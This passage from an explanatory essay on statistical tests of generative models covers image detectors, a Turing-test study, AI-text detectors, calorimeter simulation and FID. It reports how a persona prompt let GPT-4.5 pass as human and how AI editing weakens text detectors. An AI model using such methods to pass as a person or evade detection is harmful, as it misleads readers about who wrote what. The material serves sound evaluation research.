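| Positions of 68 facial landmarks | 78.3% | 76.5% | 75.0% |

The landmarks are points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Their positions contain no colour or texture, so an accuracy of 75% to 78% is good evidence that the generators also get the geometry of faces wrong. (Another network located the landmarks, and its own small errors could depend on texture, so some of the difference might come from there.)

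Rafi and colleagues report 52.6% accuracy on a single pixel. With 28,000 test images the standard error is 0.3 points, so this is more than eight standard errors above chance. Choosing the best of three classifiers can't explain a gap of that size. The paper nevertheless describes accuracies of 50% to 55% as around chance.

To check the method, the researchers also had the classifiers try to separate two random halves of a set of real handwritten digits. Accuracy stayed near 50%, so the procedure was not creating a difference. When the researchers added barely visible errors to real digits, such as a very slight blur, the classifiers found them more than 90% of the time.

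Even so, a classifier could miss large differences. A vision transformer, a type of neural network, correctly classified only 63% to 72% of close-up crops of features such as eyes and noses. After the researchers changed its training settings and made it divide the crops more finely, its accuracy rose above 98%. On right ears it reached 99%, compared with 75% for a standard residual network.

The trial also covered four text-to-image generators: Midjourney, Wukong and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Classifiers had to tell their pictures from photographs in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The classifiers were right 78% to 91% of the time at 16×16 pixels, and 59% to 69% of the time with even a single pixel. These results are harder to interpret because the developers hadn't trained these generators specifically to imitate ImageNet. The generators received only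 the category names, so a classifier might detect that their pictures typically have different colours or compositions from the photographs.

Of the four generators in the trial, Midjourney produced the images that were hardest to detect overall. All four date from 2023 or earlier, and StyleGAN2 from 2020, so the trial doesn't show how well the image generators of late 2026 would do. Text and physics provide better evidence about current systems.

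### When people are the test

Alan Turing proposed a test in 1950 in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to pick out the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each judge held both conversations at once for up to five minutes. The researchers analysed 1,023 of these games.

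Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to play a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. With the same instructions, Llama 3.1 was picked in 56%. Without the persona, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama 3.1. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of games, which shows that they weren't just guessing.

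GPT-4.5 passed by Turing's standard, but it was still distinguishable from a person. Judges chose it as the human 73% of the time, so reversing every verdict would have identified the real human at that rate. Llama's result depended on the group of judges. Online participants chose Llama as the human in 65% of games, which is significantly above half, and undergraduates did so in 45%, which is consistent with guessing.

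The judges were also a fairly weak test. In 61% of games they made small talk, and the few who said something strange or tried to override the model's instructions were more accurate. Each judge talked to GPT-4.5 with the persona only once. Someone who read a hundred of its conversations might notice that it always played the same kind of young person, whereas the human participants varied. As with the memoriser, comparing many outputs could reveal an error that can't be seen in any single one.

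### Detectors of generated text

Software can detect generated text much more reliably, at least in longer documents. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial detector, Pangram 4.1, and general language models given only a document and a request to judge it. The 36,427 documents included essays, news, fiction and academic writing, and averaged about 750 words.

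Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each detected 97% of the documents written entirely by AI. Out of 9,687 English documents known to be written by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Each detector therefore has an advantage of about 0.97 on a single document. Given the sample size, Pangram could still wrongly flag up to 0.03% of such human-written documents.

The benchmarks were public, so the language models might have seen some of the documents during training. To check this, Desai and colleagues used 200 stories from after the models' training cut-offs, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percentage points. On newer news articles, Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 that Pangram had labelled human, and other leading models flagged up to 5%. Nobody knows for certain who wrote those articles, so some of the apparent mistakes may be correct. (One of the paper's authors works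 for Pangram.)

Detectors have improved quickly. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly identified whether a human or an AI wrote the prose 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5.2, from 2026, reached 94% on the same sample. An evaluator relying on GPT-4o would have found almost no difference between human and AI writing, although the documents contained enough information to separate most of them.

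**Current models also differ from each other.** Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models, some of them from 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its accuracy was at most 35% for models from the other eight developers, and it mistook most texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's. Two models that a test can easily tell apart can't both be close to Nature, and proving this requires no human text. If the test separates them with an advantage of 0.96, its acceptance rates on their texts differ by 0.96, so its rate on human texts must differ from at least one of theirs by 0.48 or more.

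**Editing makes detection less reliable.** Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose in 81% of documents where people had supplied the ideas and AI had written or edited the text. ProseLens, another trained detector, recognised it in 48%. Part of the difficulty is deciding which documents should count as AI prose. The benchmarks count a human document as AI prose after any AI editing, and the lightest edits in one benchmark changed a median of only 2% of the words.

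*Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) tests detectors on human texts at successive stages of AI editing. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, was 96% accurate on unedited reports but 41% accurate on the sixth edited version. Its accuracy also varied by document type, from 91% on unedited essays to 53% on unedited research abstracts, where it mistook almost half of the human abstracts for AI writing. Gemini Flash was 86% accurate on the same abstracts.

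### Differences of style and errors about the world

A high advantage doesn't show what kind of error a test has found. If a model wrote election reports in a newspaper's exact style but always named the wrong winner, a detector that relies on style would miss the error, while anyone with the results could see it immediately. Another model might get every fact right but use certain phrases far more often than people do. A detector could recognise its reports almost every time, although readers could still rely on them to learn who won.

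Current detectors use both style and false statements as evidence. When Desai and colleagues asked the language models to explain their answers, the models associated Gemini's writing with clichés and invented quotations. Style is easy to change. GPT-4.5 lost most of its games without a persona but won most of them with one, so a model's usual style is a poor guide to how well it could imitate people if asked.

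Desai and colleagues partly separated content from style by including stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that the ideas came from AI in 98% of these stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. All the scores for this group are multiples of 2%, which suggests that it contained about 50 stories. So at least one detector can recognise AI-written plots after people have replaced all the wording. These plots differ in content from those people write, but that difference is not a factual error about the world.

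To find factual errors, an evaluator needs a test that checks facts. Such tests are easier to design in fields where experts have already decided which quantities matter.

### Grading simulated particle showers

When a fast particle enters a *calorimeter*, a detector that measures energy, it sets off a shower of secondary particles. Physicists simulate these showers with a program called Geant4, which follows the particles through the material. This takes a lot of computing time, so they are training generators to imitate Geant4's output more quickly. Nature here is itself a program, so evaluators can draw more real samples whenever they need them.

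*CaloChallenge 2022* (Krause, Faucci Giannelli and colleagues, 2024) compared 59 submissions on four data sets. Each shower is a list of the energies deposited in 368 to 40,500 small cells. Some classifiers received these energies directly, while others received summary features that physicists use, such as the shower's total energy and width.

The score is the *AUC*, the probability that a classifier ranks a random real shower as more likely to be real than a random generated one. A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. It also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance D. For any cut-off, the share of real showers that score above it exceeds the share of generated ones by at most D. If a share u of generated showers score above a particular generated one, at most u + D of the real showers do, and never more than all of them. Averaging over u from 0 to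 1 gives

AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − D)²/2, so D ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC))

For the two larger data sets, Krause and colleagues also used a residual network that treats a shower as a three-dimensional image. It gave many submissions a score close to 1, including some that had scored much better with the simpler network.

The same pattern appears in newer generators. Huang and Sun (2026), in *CaloArt*, report these scores for their own generator and for CaloDREAM++, an earlier one:

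| Source compared with Geant4 | Cells | Summary features | All cells, simple network | All cells, 3D network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geant4 itself | 6,480 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| CaloArt | 6,480 | 0.508 | 0.526 | 0.632 |
| CaloDREAM++ | 6,480 | 0.512 | 0.516 | 0.683 |
| CaloArt | 40,500 | 0.566 | 0.579 | 0.835 |
| CaloDREAM++ | 40,500 | 0.538 | 0.524 | 0.799 |

With 40,500 cells, the simple network's score for CaloDREAM++ shows only that the distance is at least 0.02. The 3D network's score for the same generator raises this lower bound to 0.37.

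*Fast, accurate, and precise detector simulation with vision transformers* (2025) justifies using classifiers on the grounds that a trained one approximates the likelihood ratio, which gives the best possible test. But the approximation can be poor, as Krause and colleagues showed. The summary features are calculated from the cells, so the best classifier on all the cells must do at least as well as the best one on the features. For BoloGAN, one of the submissions, the network scored 0.966 on the features but only 0.927 on the cells, so it had failed to use some of the information in the cells.

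A classifier's score also varies by chance from one training to the next. CaloArt's score of 0.632 is an average over ten trainings of the same network, with a standard deviation of 0.068. Each trained network is a valid test, so the average understates how well the best one performed. An evaluator could choose the best one and confirm its score on new showers.

A classifier that receives only some features can't detect errors in the others. *Just CaloCHILL* (2026) trains one on eight features and takes a score of 0.5 to mean that nobody can tell the showers apart. That conclusion is justified only for those eight features, which don't include the number of points where the shower deposits energy.

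However, some detectable differences may not matter, and physicists have to decide which ones do. For one data set, Krause and colleagues found that classifiers could separate two samples from slightly different versions of the Geant4 software, although the physicists had already judged the differences too small to affect their work.

### What Fréchet Inception Distance leaves out

Developers of image generators more often report the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID). A network trained to recognise objects turns each image into a list of numbers, or features. The score compares the features' means μ and covariance matrices Σ for real images with the corresponding μ′ and Σ′ for generated ones:

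FID = |μ − μ′|² + trace(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

For a single feature with standard deviations s and s′, the FID is (μ − μ′)² + (s − s′)². A generator can therefore get a perfect score by matching means, variances and correlations, even if its distribution is wrong in other ways. Suppose a feature is 1 in half of real images and −1 in the other half, but follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in generated ones. The FID is 0, yet a test that checks whether the feature is exactly 1 or −1 has an advantage of 1.

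FID is still useful for ranking generators, because a classifier may detect a bad generator and a fairly good one with the same 100% accuracy while their FIDs differ. But no fixed FID value indicates a correct model. Rafi and colleagues point out that the FID between two random halves of a collection of real images is different for digits than for faces. FID also can't be converted into an advantage, as a classifier's accuracy can.

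The CaloChallenge compared scores of this kind with classifiers. Krause and colleagues used two scores based on physical features instead of a network's features. One is a version of FID, and the other, the *kernel physics distance*, measures how similar pairs of showers are. For showers started by photons, the submission CaloDiffusion had a kernel distance of −0.01 ± 0.05 (in thousandths), so an evaluator who used only that score would have concluded that its showers were indistinguishable from Geant4's. But its score on the physical version of FID was 0.65 ± 0.13, compared with 0.12 ± 0.05 for Geant4, and a classifier given all the cells had an AUC of 0.635.

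### Why these failures are consistent with the theory

The generators in these trials pass some limited tests. Human judges in short conversations can't reliably pick out the person, and classifiers given only a few summary features find only slight errors in the best shower generators. Stronger classifiers given whole documents, whole showers, or whole images from older generators usually detect a difference, often from a single example.

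This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts that incorrect models that pass efficient tests exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Developers also train chat models to be helpful, not just to imitate human writing. An incorrect model can already pass a trained classifier when its output is compared with another model's, as happened with the watermarked images.

Even a memoriser could pass Rafi and colleagues' test on faces if its list held ten million new photographs, taken in the same way as the real ones. The classifier would train on 56,000 of the memoriser's outputs, so fewer than 0.6% of the outputs in the test set would also appear in the training set. The rest would be ordinary real photographs, so the classifier's true accuracy could be at most about 50.3%, which is too close to 50% to detect reliably with 28,000 test images. A check for duplicates would still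 expose the memoriser, since its 70,000 outputs would contain about 245 matching pairs.
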